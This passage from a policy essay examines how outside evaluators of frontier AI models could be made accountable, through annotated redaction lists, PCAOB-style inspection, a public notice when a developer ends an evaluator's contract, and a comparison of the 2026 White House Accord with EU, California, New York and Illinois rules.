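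An AI evaluator could publish the same kind of list. An entry might read: "Cut 14 removed two paragraphs at the developer's request to protect a monitoring method. We think cutting one paragraph would have been enough. With the missing material included, the risk looks somewhat higher." This would give an attacker very little information, but if 18 of the 20 entries said that the missing material made the risk look higher, readers would know that the public version was too reassuring.

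Evaluators would have to judge each cut themselves, because the label "trade secret" is too broad to show whether a cut is reasonable. An article in Lawfare notes that the term can cover an AI company's "knowledge of what does not work". That could include knowledge that a safeguard fails. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from a network of government AI institutes and published by the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to share enough for people to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. That is a sensible aim, but a developer and an evaluator could both claim to follow it and still disagree about which paragraphs to cut.

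Producing separate confidential and public reports also takes time. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 85 person-days reviewing a Google system for processing private data, and another 15 on the public summary.

The public would still have to trust the evaluator's description of what was cut, and trust whoever received the full report to act on it. Board members may not want to embarrass their own company. A regulator is a better recipient, although Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had the findings they needed and still acted too late.

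### Who would check the evaluators?

Readers who can't see an evaluator's files might trust its work more if an inspector could check those files. In finance, a firm has to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a US-listed company. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients annually, and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine a firm, restrict its work or end its registration. In 2024, it fined KPMG's Dutch firm a record $25 million because hundreds of staff had shared answers to training exams and the firm had misled investigators about it.

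In 2024, the inspectors concluded that the auditor had lacked enough evidence for its opinion in 39% of the audits they examined, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest firms the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The accounts in those audits weren't necessarily false. If Tarn's auditor counted too few bicycles, the audit would be deficient even if every bicycle was there. Inspectors also pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, investors have a rough idea of how often auditors gather too little evidence, while nobody can give a comparable figure for AI evaluators.

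Some evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that blocked them. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more material weaknesses in clients' controls.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with a system for accrediting evaluators. Its inspectors could read the contract and the unredacted evidence behind a report on a frontier model, check that the evidence supported the conclusions, and publish any failings without revealing the developer's secrets. This remedy can protect nearly every legitimate secret, as long as the public trusts the inspectors and whoever appoints them.

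Nobody has tried inspecting AI evaluators, and there are three obstacles. The first is that inspectors need rules to inspect against, and AI evaluators have few. The second is staffing, because the people best able to judge METR's work mostly know its staff or work for a rival evaluator or a developer. The third is cost. Having evaluators inspect each other would be cheaper, but large accounting firms did this before 2002, and Deloitte's clean review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, came out about a month after Enron went bankrupt.

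The third obstacle is political. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill. The SEC then pushed out the PCAOB's chair, cut its 2026 budget by about 9%, and in January 2026 named four new members to its five-person board. The new leaders may run it well, but if a regulator more than 20 years old can come this close to abolition, a new one for AI would be easy to weaken, especially if developers disliked its findings.

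### A notice when an evaluator leaves

A much cheaper remedy would be to copy the notice that Tarn has to publish when it changes auditor. Suppose Hollin, the fictional developer, ends an evaluator's contract. Within four business days, it would publish a form with these fields:

1. **Dates.** When the work began, when it should have ended and when it did end.
2. **How it ended.** Hollin ended it, the evaluator withdrew, the contract expired, or Hollin restricted access so much that the evaluator couldn't finish.
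3. **Who decided.** The decision-maker's position, and whether they were responsible for the system under evaluation.
4. **Unpublished work.** Any reports still to come, and whether the evaluator remains free to publish them.
5. **Disagreements.** Any in the past two years over findings, access, redactions or publication, including those the two sides resolved.
6. **Warnings.** Whether the evaluator had told Hollin that it couldn't rely on Hollin's information, or that Hollin was neglecting a serious risk.
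7. **Accusations.** Whether either side accuses the other of a breach, of what general kind, who investigated, and whether the accused side disputes it.
8. **Freedom to speak.** Whether the evaluator may answer questions from its successor and from the public.
9. **The evaluator's reply.** Up to 200 words, within ten business days.

If Hollin missed its deadline, the evaluator could publish the form itself. The two sides could agree to all this in their contract, without waiting for a law.

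The form would not have covered the dispute at OpenAI, which dismissed METR's technical contact but didn't end METR's work. Developers should also announce when they dismiss an employee appointed to deal with an evaluator. The notice would give only the date and the evaluator's name. It would omit the reason for the dismissal, because anyone in such a small field could guess who the employee was, and a published accusation could ruin their career.

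The first objection, that a notice could expose secrets, is fairly easy to answer because most of the fields require only dates and categories. If Hollin discloses a disagreement about "a gap in monitoring", an attacker learns that there is a gap but not where it is. If even this reveals too much, Hollin could write "a disagreement about redactions". It could also call a secret model "an unreleased model". The evaluator's reply is riskier because Hollin doesn't control it. A neutral reviewer could remove a dangerous detail from the reply, but shouldn't be able to delay the rest of the notice.

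A more serious objection is that developers might stop inviting evaluators, since most evaluations are voluntary. Suppose ten developers allow outside evaluations and two would rather stop than risk an embarrassing notice. The public would get better information about disputes at eight companies but lose the evaluations of the other two. Those two might have the most to hide, or they might just be more cautious about legal risk. It would make sense to start with evaluations that a developer has publicly promised or that a law requires, since dropping those would also hurt the developer. Publishing the same form when a contract simply expires would also help, because most notices would then be routine and a notice alone would not look like an accusation.

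The last objection is that lawyers would fill the form with standard wording, as they have in finance. "The parties had differing views on scope" could describe almost anything. Dates and yes-or-no answers are harder to make vague and easier to prove false. But both sides could still tick "no disagreement", the developer to look good and the evaluator to get another contract. The form works when at least one side is willing to contradict the other. No developer seems to have tried such a form.

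### Which rules have legal force

The White House Accord has the nearest deadlines but is not legally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

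On 3 December 2026, the government and the six companies set deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team and hire its outside examiner by 31 December. It should have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee review its compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the examiners have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December hiring deadline just by signing a contract. It would also be hiring an examiner to judge its controls a month before the minimum standards for those controls are due.

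Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The complaint is correct, although Desai's company sells this kind of assurance and would gain from stricter rules. Without those definitions, two companies could keep the same promise with examinations of very different quality.

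The laws go further, though unevenly.

| | Status in December 2026 | Access for outsiders | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Promised, with no minimum | None required |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is binding; companies choose whether to sign the Code | The Commission can compel it; signatories must normally give it to evaluators | Summaries, where necessary |
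| California | In force | None required | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model |
| New York | In force from 1 January 2027 | None required | Broadly like California |
| Illinois | Signed; audits start on 1 January 2028 | Through a compulsory annual audit | A summary of the audit |
| Federal bill on verification organisations | Not law | None yet | None yet |

None of them appears to require a developer to announce that it has dismissed an evaluator.

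The European Union has the strongest power to demand access. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission uses this access for its own enforcement, and the public has no right to see what it finds.

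The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe and cases where a developer looked for a qualified evaluator but couldn't find one. Signatories send a full report on each model to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where the risks make it necessary. This is a kind of split report, but no evaluator has to comment on what the summary leaves out. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused.

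California requires a large developer to state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model, but it doesn't require any outside involvement. The law also has a mild version of the Vaughn index. A developer that redacts a published document must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as security and secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years. But the developer writes that description itself, so readers don't learn whether anyone else thought the redaction was reasonable. New York's law will create an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, but it doesn't require an outside evaluation either.

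The federal bill would have the government license private verification organisations. Licensing could exclude unqualified evaluators, and the threat of losing a licence would give the rest a reason to be careful. But licensing alone wouldn't stop developers from picking the most lenient organisation. According to MINT Research, Brundage has suggested a rule under which developers "can pay but not select".

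The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, comes closest to the rules for listed companies. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission an independent audit of their compliance every year and publish a summary. A developer may pass the audit by following weak rules, and the summary may leave out most of what matters. Still, these developers won't be able to avoid an unwelcome report by declining an audit. That removes the best argument against a departure notice, and Illinois has a year to add one before the audits begin.
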